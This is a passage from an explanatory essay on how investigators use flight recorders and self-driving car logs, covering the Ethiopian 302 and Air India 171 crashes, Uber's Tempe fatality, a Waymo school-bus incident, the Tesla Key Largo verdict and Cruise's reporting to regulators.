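EAIB named repeated nose-down commands from MCAS as the most probable cause of the accident and described the system's activation as unrecoverable. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was part of the probable cause but objected to "unrecoverable". Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* quotes the NTSB's view that "appropriate crew management of the event" under existing procedures would have let the pilots recover. The NTSB (2022) published its comments on its own website because EAIB had not included them in the final report.

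The recording shows that thrust stayed high and that the pilots' trim inputs were too small to undo what MCAS had done, but it can't on its own prove the NTSB's claim that the crew could have recovered. To conclude that better inputs would have saved the aircraft, an investigator also needs its handling characteristics, the procedures in force and some evidence of what real crews can manage. Some of that evidence comes from the flight that the Lion Air aircraft made the day before it crashed, when MCAS also activated repeatedly and the pilots used the cutout switches and landed safely. But they had an extra pilot in the cockpit, and they flipped the switches at a lower speed than the Ethiopian crew did.

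BEA was more interested in what happened before MCAS activated. Aviation Week's *French, U.S. Investigators* reports that much of BEA's analysis covers the 75 seconds between the start of the stall warning and the first MCAS command. MCAS can't explain anything the pilots did in that period. According to FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, BEA wanted EAIB to explain why the crew didn't apply the checklists, used the autopilot contrary to procedures, didn't reduce thrust and later made too little use of the electric trim. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* quotes BEA's conclusion that these "inadequate actions" played a role in the chain of events.

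The recorded values support this list fairly well. They also show how ordinary actions led to MCAS activating, which it could not do with the flaps down or the autopilot on. The captain asked for the flaps to be raised at 05:39:45, the autopilot disconnected ten seconds later, and the first MCAS command followed at 05:40:00. If the crew had left the flaps down while they worked out why the stall warning was on, MCAS would have stayed inactive. This conclusion relies on the software's design as well as the recording, and it is about as certain as a counterfactual can be. It doesn't mean the pilots should have known this, because raising the flaps after take-off is routine and they had no reason to think it would create a new hazard.

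Flight recorders don't store the facts needed to judge whether "inadequate" is fair. The captain had about 8,100 flying hours, but the first officer had only 361. BEA complained that EAIB had not analysed the crew's behaviour in relation to their training and experience, or to how the airline organised its training. An investigator would look for this information in training files, simulator records and interviews with other pilots at the airline.

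The agencies also disagreed about what the crew had been told. The EAIB report found that flight crews lacked documentation on MCAS. The NTSB called this misleading because Boeing had given the information to every 737 MAX operator four months before the crash. Aviation Week adds that regulators, including Ethiopia's, had ordered airlines to pass on Boeing's instructions for stopping unwanted stabiliser movement, but without formal training. So the pilots probably had a document about the problem but had never practised handling it in a simulator.

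Much of this dispute is about emphasis. Both EAIB and the NTSB included MCAS among the causes, and an accident can result from a bad design and a struggling crew together. The disagreement about the sensor failure is different, because a bird and a production fault are rival explanations of the same event. Both agencies also had reasons to favour their own reading, since Ethiopia's government owns the airline and the NTSB represented the country that built and certified the aircraft. Those interests don't make either agency wrong, but they are a reason to look at the evidence each one added to the recording.

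### Two warnings that the recorder did not store

The investigators also disagreed about whether two messages appeared on the pilots' displays. One, "IAS DISAGREE", warns that the captain's and first officer's airspeed readings differ. The other, "ALT DISAGREE", does the same for altitude. The flight data recorder stored the readings but not the messages.

The argument that the airspeed and altitude messages appeared is based on the display's design. The airspeed message should appear when the left and right airspeeds differ by more than 5 knots for more than 5 seconds, and the altitude message when the two altitudes differ by more than 200 feet for more than 5 seconds. For about two and a half minutes of the flight, the right airspeed was 20 to 25 knots higher than the left. If the display software worked as its manual describes, the airspeed message must have been on the screen.

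The 737 MAX had a message, "AOA DISAGREE", for when the two angle-of-attack vanes differ. Boeing meant it to work on every aircraft, but because of a software error it worked only on those with an optional angle-of-attack gauge. Ethiopian's aircraft didn't have the gauge, so the message couldn't appear. An investigator who relied on Boeing's original intentions would have wrongly concluded that the crew saw it.

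The pilots' silence about a message also does not establish that it was missing. On Air France 447, the stall warning sounded, but the pilots never mentioned it. Running the same display software on a test bench with the recorded speeds and altitudes would be a better check.

Whether the airspeed message appeared affects how harshly to judge the crew, because the message directs pilots to the unreliable-airspeed checklist. If it appeared, BEA's complaint about missed checklists is stronger. If it didn't, the pilots had to work out for themselves that a shaking control column, a heater caution and mismatched speeds all came from one broken vane.

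### How investigators judged the design

Relying on one angle-of-attack vane was an unsound design, but the flight recording alone couldn't establish that. The recording shows that MCAS did what its designers had specified. When it received a high angle-of-attack reading with the flaps up and the autopilot off, it pushed the nose down. The recording also shows that a second vane was working and gave a reading about 59 degrees lower. To show that Boeing should have used the second vane, investigators turned to certification and design documents, most of them written years before the flight.

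US certification practice grades each possible failure by its effects. If a failure could be catastrophic, the manufacturer must show that it is extremely improbable and that no single fault can cause it. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", a much milder category that allowed MCAS to rely on one sensor. In choosing this rating, Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem.

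The NTSB examined that assumption in a September 2019 report. Boeing had tested it in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, and its test pilots coped. But the tests did not include the failure most likely to trigger MCAS, a false angle-of-attack reading. Such a reading also sets off the stall warning and makes the two pilots' airspeed and altitude displays disagree, so a real crew would face several alarms at once. The NTSB had therefore criticised Boeing's assumptions about pilots three years before it criticised EAIB for neglecting the crew's performance, and the two criticisms are compatible.

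A committee of the US House of Representatives obtained internal Boeing records showing that people at the company had noticed the risk, and published its findings in 2020. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and described the result as catastrophic. In 2015, a Boeing engineer asked colleagues in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor.

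Boeing had also made MCAS more powerful during development. The system was originally meant for high-speed manoeuvres, activated only when both g-force and angle of attack were high, and could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended it to lower speeds, dropped the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. An international panel of regulators found in 2019 that Boeing had not evaluated MCAS as one complete function in the certification documents it submitted.

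After the Lion Air crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, estimated in writing that without a fix the 737 MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The estimate is important for judging whether that decision was sound, because the FAA had it before flight 302.

None of this depends on whether a bird or an electrical fault disabled the vane. Vanes fail for both reasons, and a design with this much control over the aircraft has to tolerate either. Boeing's revised software compares the two vanes' readings and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, so it would not have activated with the values recorded on flight 302. The cause of the failure matters for other purposes, such as deciding whether to inspect Boeing's wiring or the airport's bird control.

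### Air India 171: what moved the fuel switches?

In a more recent crash, the recorder data show to the second when the decisive event happened, but the published evidence doesn't establish what caused it. On 12 June 2025, Air India flight 171, a Boeing 787 bound for London, crashed just after take-off from Ahmedabad, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground.

India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) issued a preliminary report a month later. According to a summary of the report in *Air India 171 final report due in 2-3 weeks, court told* (James, 2026), the fuel control switches of both engines moved from RUN to CUTOFF about three seconds after lift-off, and both engines lost thrust. The switches moved within a second of each other. The voice recorder captured one pilot asking the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other answering that he hadn't, according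 to Fortune (2025). About ten seconds after the cutoff, the switches began returning to RUN. The engines started to relight, but the aircraft was too low to recover.

The recorder stores the state of each switch as an electrical signal, but not what changed that state. A pilot might have moved the switches deliberately or by mistake. Something might have knocked them, although each has a lock and has to be lifted before it will move. An electrical fault might have changed the signal without either switch moving. The pilots' exchange makes it seem likely that one of them moved the switches, since one apparently believed that the other had done it. But the preliminary report paraphrased the exchange and didn't identify the speakers, and a pilot who saw the engines lose fuel might have assumed that his colleague was responsible.

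The Federation of Indian Pilots said that the report's paraphrased conversation and selective treatment of the evidence pointed readers towards pilot error. It joined the captain's father in asking India's Supreme Court for an independent inquiry. Gajara's *AI-171 Crash* reports that a pilots' body also opposed the interim statement the AAIB prepared for the first anniversary, warning that it would cause confusion. On the anniversary, the AAIB repeated that its preliminary report was never meant to assign blame, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AAIB Issues Interim Statement On Ahmedabad Plane Crash Probe* (2026).

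The locks have drawn particular attention because the FAA warned in 2018 that the locking feature on some Boeing fuel switches could be disengaged. The inspection it suggested was not mandatory, and Air India had not done it. In July 2025, FAA head Bryan Bedford said with "a high level of confidence" that the crash didn't appear to involve a mechanical problem with the fuel control unit. FLYING's *FAA's Bedford Rules Out Mechanical Problem With Fuel Switches* reports that FAA staff had tested the devices and inspected them on working aircraft.

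A year later, in July 2026, a minister told parliament that a detailed examination of a fuel control switch, including its locking mechanism, had found no abnormality. The switch came from a different Boeing 787, but many people thought that the crashed aircraft's own switch had been cleared. IANS's *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane* (2026) and Xinhua's *Indian gov't says no defects found in fuel switch* (2026) both reported the finding as being about the crashed aircraft. The New Indian Express' *Govt says Boeing found no fault in Dreamliner fuel switch* (2026) quotes the minister's written reply and traces the test to flight AI132, whose crew had reported a problem with a switch in London that February. Bakaya and Sharma's *Air India Crash Probe* (2026) also reports the government's clarification that the test belonged to a separate investigation.

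The result is therefore only weak evidence about flight 171. It makes a flaw common to all such switches slightly less likely, but it is not evidence of the condition of flight 171's two switches. Proof that both locks had worked perfectly would make an accidental knock less likely, but it would not establish which pilot moved the switches or why, or rule out an electrical fault. A camera of the kind BEA recommended after Air France 447 would probably have shown whether a hand was at the switches.

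The AAIB has looked for other evidence. A July 2026 court filing mentioned a review of the cockpit voice recording and a "psychological autopsy", a study of a dead person's state of mind. The filing did not identify the person or disclose any findings (The Express Tribune, *Air India crash probe enters final stages after cockpit recorder, psychology reviews*, 2026). The government has also told the court about four simulation tests (Prokerala, *AI-171 probe in final stage, report being finalised under international rules*, 2026).

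On 18 November 2026 the government, which had already missed an October date for the final report, told the Supreme Court that it was two to three weeks away. James reports that the AAIB cited a legal ban on sharing the cockpit voice recordings, and that the court will wait for the report before deciding on an independent inquiry. The AAIB had not published the report by 21 November.

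## The Uber crash in Tempe: a detailed log of a car that misread a pedestrian

Flight 171's recorder stored the state of two switches but not what moved them. A self-driving car can keep a more detailed record of its own processing, including what its sensors detected and how its software labelled each object and predicted its path. The best-known log of this kind comes from Tempe, Arizona, where an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road at 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car.

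Most of the figures here come from the NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was a Volvo XC90. Uber had added its own driving software, eight radars, eleven cameras and a roof-mounted lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency.

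### The last six seconds

The software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. Uber gave the investigators a playback of the sensor data, which they used to build this timeline of how the software treated Herzberg.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | other | standing still |
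| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |
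| 0.2 | 40.5 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg to the right. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

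The speed column shows the car slowing by more than 5 mph in the last two and a half seconds. It was slowing for a right turn at the next junction, under a plan the software had made 3.6 seconds before impact. Someone with only the speeds and labels could mistake the slowdown for a response to Herzberg.

### Why repeated doubt never slowed the car

The software used labels to predict movement. If it labelled an object in a traffic lane as a vehicle or a bicycle, it usually assigned the object the goal of travelling along that lane. It then predicted a path from the goal and the object's tracking history (its earlier positions). An object labelled "other" had no goal. The software treated it as standing still and ignored it unless it was already in the car's way.

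Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the tracking history. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical paper in the investigation's public file, shows the effect in a table. At 4.2 seconds before impact, the label changed to "vehicle", so the software had no history to use and predicted that the object would stay still. By 3.9 seconds, the label had lasted long enough for the software to have some history, and it predicted that the object would move along the left lane. Then the label changed again, and the software stopped using that history too. Neither prediction put Herzberg in the car's path, so neither triggered braking.

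The discarded positions would have supported a much better prediction. A straight line through two of them would have predicted the danger almost four seconds before impact. Herzberg was about 10 feet from the median when the radar first detected her. By the lane widths in the final report, the left lane began about 20 feet from the median, and she reached it 1.7 seconds later, so she was walking at nearly 6 feet per second. At that pace she would cross the 13.6-foot lane in about 2.3 seconds and enter the car's lane roughly 1.5 seconds before impact, which is when the log first records her there. This calculation is rough, and it's easier for an investigator who already knows that every detection was the same person.

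A human driver who couldn't tell what was in the road would probably slow down, but Uber's software had no equivalent rule. It changed the car's plan when an object's predicted path crossed the car's own path, but not merely because it kept relabelling the object.

The system's uncertainty is also hard to see in the log. Each row has one definite label, and the published timeline gives no probabilities, so a reader can't tell whether "bicycle" was almost certain or barely ahead of "other". Readers can see the uncertainty only by comparing rows. Recorded probabilities would help if they were well calibrated.

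The software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian, but even that label might not have been enough for it to predict that she would cross the road. It didn't assign a goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so it could predict that they would cross only from their observed speed, and only if it kept labelling them as pedestrians for long enough.

### One second of deliberate delay

Uber called the pause before braking "action suppression". It applied when avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 0.71 g, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. During the pause, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The safety driver could take over but got no alert when the pause began. If the collision was still avoidable afterwards, the car braked up to its limits. If it wasn't, the car sounded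 an alert and slowed gradually, even though braking hard would have reduced the force of the impact.

Uber's reason was to avoid reacting to false alarms, since a test car that brakes hard for no reason is also dangerous. The NTSB accepted that a brief pause might be technically reasonable in a system still under development, but objected to combining it with a rule against hard braking when a crash was unavoidable.

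The pause probably mattered less than the earlier failure to predict Herzberg's path. Under Uber's limit on how fast braking could build up, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted braking, but it had only 1.2 seconds before impact. Removing the pause alone would have reduced the impact speed somewhat. Uber later removed the pause, raised the build-up limit to 20 and allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe.

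### A second writer for the speed, but not for the labels

Volvo's own control modules store between 8 and 15 seconds of data around an impact. The NTSB compared this data with Uber's log and found that the two records of the car's motion were consistent. But Volvo's modules did not record how Uber's software had labelled Herzberg, so the investigators had to rely on data from the company under investigation. There is no sign that Uber altered its log, which reflected poorly on the company.

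The Volvo's factory safety system detects pedestrians and has a module that records when it activates, which could have provided an independent record. Uber's software switched that system off whenever it took control of the car, which removed a possible safeguard and meant that the module recorded nothing about the system's operation on this trip.

The video was misleading in a different way, because it suggests that nobody could have seen Herzberg until about two seconds before impact, when she first appears on the forward-facing cameras. Four nights later, police put an officer with a bicycle and dark clothes like hers on the same stretch of road. A second officer, driving the crash car slowly towards the site, could see the first from 637 feet away. NTSB investigators who were there found the road much better lit than it looks on the video.

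### Design choices that were outside the log

The log shows how the car failed to predict Herzberg's path. The NTSB examined Uber's assumptions, alternatives and management to judge whether the company should have put such a car on a public road.

The misreading started with the software's design, which didn't allow for jaywalking. Yet Uber trained its safety drivers to expect jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course. Drivers told investigators that they met jaywalkers routinely, and Uber's cars had covered this route about 50,000 times. The company plainly knew about the hazard. Software under development will misclassify things, so the NTSB criticised Uber for having too few other protections for when it did.

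Volvo's automatic braking was one such protection. Uber and Volvo had considered it incompatible with Uber's software because both sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for handling two conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. However, Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors. The system's stated speed range for pedestrians also ended at 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, then staged the crash on a closed course at the correct speed, and the standard Volvo either missed the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it, which makes Volvo's result more convincing. Uber solved both compatibility problems after the crash. This suggests that it could have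 kept the braking on, but doesn't show how long the work would have taken in 2017.

Uber also ran the crash data through its September 2018 software and reported that the new version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and would have braked in time to avoid her. This test was a replay, which means rerunning a system from a recorded situation with something changed. Uber could run it because the car had stored raw sensor data as well as labels. The result is decent evidence that the software changes addressed this crash. But Uber ran the test itself, months after learning exactly what had gone wrong, so the result is weak evidence of how the new version would handle a different pedestrian.

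Uber had also reduced the staff in each car. Until autumn 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to note unusual events on a laptop. Uber then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) noted that Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, used two people per car. A second person could have spotted Herzberg and would have made it awkward for the driver to look at a phone.

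Uber already had a log that could have exposed the problem, because a camera in every car filmed the driver. Supervisors seldom looked at the footage unless someone had reported a violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 drivers who had broken the phone rule, and dismissed nine of them. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had ever reviewed Vasquez's footage. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also served as safety manager.

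### What the driver was looking at

The driver-facing video shows that Vasquez looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. The final glance began about six seconds before impact and lasted five.

In her interview with the NTSB, the safety operator said she had been using the tablet just before the crash. The tablet's log contradicts this, because it recorded no input from her in the 19 minutes before the crash. The log can't rule out that she looked at the screen without touching it, but the video shows her looking lower down, at a spot where she had put a phone before the trip. The phone was out of the camera's view. Records that police obtained from video services show that her account streamed a television programme throughout the drive.

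Her lawyers later said that she was instead reading Uber's staff messaging app on a work phone on her knee, while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat (Newsday, 2023). The streaming record proves that the show was playing, but not that she was watching it. The NTSB's version fits the video better. No trial tested the lawyers' account, in which Uber's own messages distracted her.

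Either way, she was not watching the road. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

### The NTSB's findings and the criminal case

The NTSB gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It found that Uber contributed by assessing safety risks inadequately, overseeing drivers ineffectively and doing too little to prevent automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It attributed all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing.

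Like the aviation investigators in earlier cases, the NTSB doesn't assign fault, and US law bars parties from using its reports in a civil suit for damages. Prosecutors had to make their own decisions about criminal charges. The county attorney reviewing the case against Uber found no basis for criminal liability in March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its findings on Uber's safety culture. The attorney's short letter did not explain the reasoning.

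Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (Shepardson, *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*, 2023). Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family, and Vasquez was the only one convicted.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern a moral crumple zone. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that control over an automated system is spread among its designers, managers, software and operators, but people still look for one person in charge, both in law and in public opinion. The blame falls on the nearest human, who may have had little control. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Here the operator absorbs the blame,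 which protects the technology and the company behind it. The crash of Air France 447 is one of Elish's main examples.

Uber removed the second employee and disabled the factory automatic braking, then relied on one driver to watch a machine that rarely failed. The NTSB reviewed the research and concluded that people are very poor at this job. Vasquez, the driver, had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. One of her lawyers told the court that, with no second employee in the car, it was "not a question of if but when". The logs make it easier to focus on her, because they record the timing of her glances to a fraction of a second but contain nothing about Uber's decision to use one driver.

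The reply is that the safety driver had a real duty and could have carried it out. Uber had trained her for three weeks, forbidden phone use and told her to keep her hands near the wheel and her foot near the brake. She could have stopped the car at any moment. "The defendant had one job and one job only," the prosecutor said. That job was to watch the road, which would have given her at least two seconds to respond, compared with the 0.2 seconds left after the alert. In the Arizona State Law Journal, *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* questions whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. That would be a strong point if her job had been to react to the alert.

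People disagree mainly about what counts as control. Vasquez had full control of the brakes, but few people can stay alert for hours with nothing to do. That might excuse a wandering mind, but it is a much weaker excuse for watching a television programme. Elish's argument is therefore a fairly weak defence of Vasquez. It is a much stronger criticism of how the authorities treated Uber, because Vasquez's negligence doesn't reduce the company's responsibility for a system in which one inattentive person could cause a death. A prosecutor may still have been right that Uber's conduct didn't meet the legal test for a crime, but nobody outside the prosecutor's office can check that without published reasons.

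### A robotaxi that asked a person for help

Newer robotaxis have no driver on board, and some of their records include exchanges with remote staff. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one such exchange in Austin, Texas. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, without hurting anyone.

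Unlike the Tempe timeline, this record contains an explicit sign of doubt, which led the car to stop and query the agent. The log also separates the software's part in the mistake from the agent's. The bus's cameras, which film passing traffic, provided a second record. But the question and answer don't explain why the agent was wrong. An investigator would need the images on the agent's screen, the time allowed for an answer, the agent's training and workload, and the reason Waymo's software let one "No" override whatever had made the car stop.

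The NTSB's account of the Waymo school bus incident described the agent's answer and said the probable cause was still under investigation. Two days later, School Bus Fleet blamed the agent in the headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), although the NTSB had not determined this. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months. As with Vasquez, the agent's mistake is the one the log records most clearly, but five human drivers also passed the same bus.

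The Austin incident came a month after Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles for a software update. In November 2026 NHTSA was examining whether the recall had worked (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). NHTSA had opened its first investigation in October 2025, after a Waymo car passed a school bus in Atlanta. The document opening that investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, lists one report of the problem, which came from the media. It lists no reports from the manufacturer, even though the manufacturer's cars record their own driving.

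## Tesla, Cruise and the UN rules: who holds the driving record

Manufacturers such as Waymo usually hold their cars' driving records. They decide what the car stores, receive the uploads, and often have the only software that can read them, so police, courts and injured people depend on what the manufacturer hands over. Tesla told the lawyers for two crash victims that it could not find data the car had sent it. The robotaxi company Cruise had a detailed record of a crash but left the worst part of the crash out of its written reports. United Nations rules now require some automated cars to keep a minimum record, but that record contains very little.

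### The crash file that Tesla said it could not find

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. This driver-assistance package steers within the lane and controls speed, but the driver remains responsible for watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon was killed and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

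Within about three minutes of the crash, the car packed its video, sensor data and crash-recorder data into one file, sent it to Tesla and deleted its own copy. This account comes from Electrek (2025), a trade news site that is very critical of Tesla but was working from the trial transcript. Deleting a file after uploading it may be routine, but it left Tesla with the only usable copy. Electrek reports that the police tried repeatedly to get the data and failed.

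The victims' side still had access to the contents of the car's Autopilot computer, and hired Alan Moore, an engineer who reconstructs crashes, to recover the data. FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in $243m ruling* quotes a Washington Post account of how greentheonly, a hacker known for recovering data from wrecked Teslas, examined a forensic copy of the computer's contents. Within minutes he found crash data marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received the file. Deleting a file often just marks its space as free, so the contents can survive until something else overwrites them.

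The confirmation may have been as valuable as the data, because until then nobody outside Tesla could test the company's statement that it didn't have the file. Outsiders also have to know that such a file exists before they can ask for it. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the engineer Philip Koopman, who had no direct knowledge of this case, explained that a Tesla "phones home after the crash" with data that include whether Autopilot was on.

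One of Tesla's trial lawyers later told the Washington Post that the company hadn't thought it had the data. That is possible, since large companies lose track of files. The recovered confirmation is strong evidence that Tesla's earlier answers were wrong, but much weaker evidence that the people who gave them knew it.

### What the Tesla data showed, and how the jury divided fault

Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the facts both sides agreed on in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Autopilot's cruise control was limited to 45 mph on that road, and McGee had overridden it by pressing the accelerator. About 66 seconds before impact, the dashboard warned him that cruise control would not brake while he did this. The car then detected a stop sign, the stop line, the edge of the road, a pedestrian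 and the Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and never applied its emergency brakes. Autopilot aborted 1.65 seconds before impact, with a visual alert but no explanation.

Even with this much detail, the two sides disagreed about how much of Autopilot had been working. Autopilot stays engaged when the driver presses the accelerator by up to 20%, and McGee had not pressed harder than that. But the two sides disputed whether pressing it at all had switched off the speed control and the automatic emergency braking. The question of whether Autopilot was on therefore had no yes-or-no answer, and settling the dispute required evidence about how Tesla had designed the system.

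The car had also recorded how McGee usually drove. In three months he had 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot locks out an inattentive driver. He frequently bypassed the lockout by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and switching Autopilot on again. On the day of the crash he had already had one strikeout and five audible warnings. Tesla recorded the misuse but didn't significantly restrict his use of Autopilot. Its manual limited Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, to highways and limited-access roads, but the software let drivers use it on two-lane county roads like this one. These facts, most of which predate the crash, are relevant to whether the design was sound.

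The evidence against McGee was at least as strong. He told the emergency operator, "I was looking down." He accepted that watching for stop signs was his job, but testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. The victims' experts also made concessions. Moore had never firmly concluded that the emergency brakes should have activated. Mary Cummings, their expert on driver behaviour, agreed that it would be speculative to say McGee would have left his phone alone without Autopilot, and the car's data cannot show whether he would have.

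In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the award against Tesla was $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. The 33% figure is a judgment about how to weigh a driver's negligence against a company's, and no measurement in the log could have produced it. A commentary from Marquette University Law School interprets the verdict as agreement that Tesla should have limited Autopilot to suitable roads and monitored drivers better. Its discussion of the punitive damages also mentions suggestions at trial that Tesla had deleted data, but the verdict is not a finding that Tesla hid the file on purpose.

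In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory award. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also filed a brief supporting Tesla, lists the appeal as pending.

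### Why the Cruise car moved again

The Cruise crash happened in San Francisco on the night of 2 October 2023. A Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then drove on about 20 feet with her underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired an engineering firm, Exponent, to analyse the car's data, and a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to review its dealings with regulators. It then filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services (Cruise, 2024). In Exponent's timeline, time zero is the moment the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

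| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | Nissan hits the woman; Cruise car, at 17.6 mph, does not predict that she will enter its path |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.3 | Software labels her correctly for the last time |
| −0.25 | Car starts to brake and steer because something is in front of it |
| 0 | Car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | Car stops |
| 1.83 | Car moves off again, reaching 7.7 mph |
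| 3.8 | Traction control activates because her body is resisting the car's movement |
| 5.8 | Uneven wheel rotation puts the car into a fault state, which makes it stop |
| 8.8 | Car comes to rest |

The car moved off because its software had recorded the wrong kind of collision. The software located an impact from the object's tracked position just beforehand. The lidar detected only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane, so the software classified the collision as a side impact. It therefore tried to pull over into the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop and staying there, as it would have done after a frontal collision. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so it drove on to find a place to stop.

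In Tempe, Uber's software couldn't predict a pedestrian's path because it kept changing her label. Exponent ruled out a similar explanation for the dragging, because after a collision Cruise's software treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as it would a pedestrian. The error that mattered was in the software's estimate of where the woman Cruise's car dragged was. A camera on the car's left side showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, so Exponent could check that estimate against the footage.

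Exponent thought the first impact may have been unavoidable, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. But it thought an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking. Both judgments needed more than the log, including calculations of stopping distance and research on how drivers react. All the vehicle data came from Cruise, and Exponent warned that it could not guarantee that the material was accurate or complete.

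### What Cruise told its regulators

Cruise knew about the dragging within hours. At 3:45 am an engineer posted in an internal channel with 77 members that the car had moved after the collision, apparently with the woman still under it. More than 100 employees knew by the time Cruise met regulators later that day. According to notes from the meeting to prepare for NHTSA, a company lawyer considered the car's movement the "biggest issue candidly".

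Nobody raised the dragging with NHTSA. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video that showed everything and then wait for questions, but the presenter's internet connection kept failing and the regulators didn't see the whole recording. Cruise sent them the full video at 1:40 pm. An hour later it filed a written report that omitted the dragging, although the form called for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". The paralegal who drafted it said he didn't know about the dragging at the time. In a second report a week later, Cruise stated that there were no updates. NHTSA's *Consent Order* dates the first written report that described the dragging to 3 November, a month after the crash.

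Cruise gave journalists less information than it gave the regulators. It showed them a video that ended before the dragging, and its press team kept telling them that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, even after senior members of that team knew this was false.

NHTSA says it discovered the omission by watching the video, which it had the authority to request and received the same day. The Tesla victims' lawyers, by contrast, spent years looking for their recording. A regulator that received only written reports would have had no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

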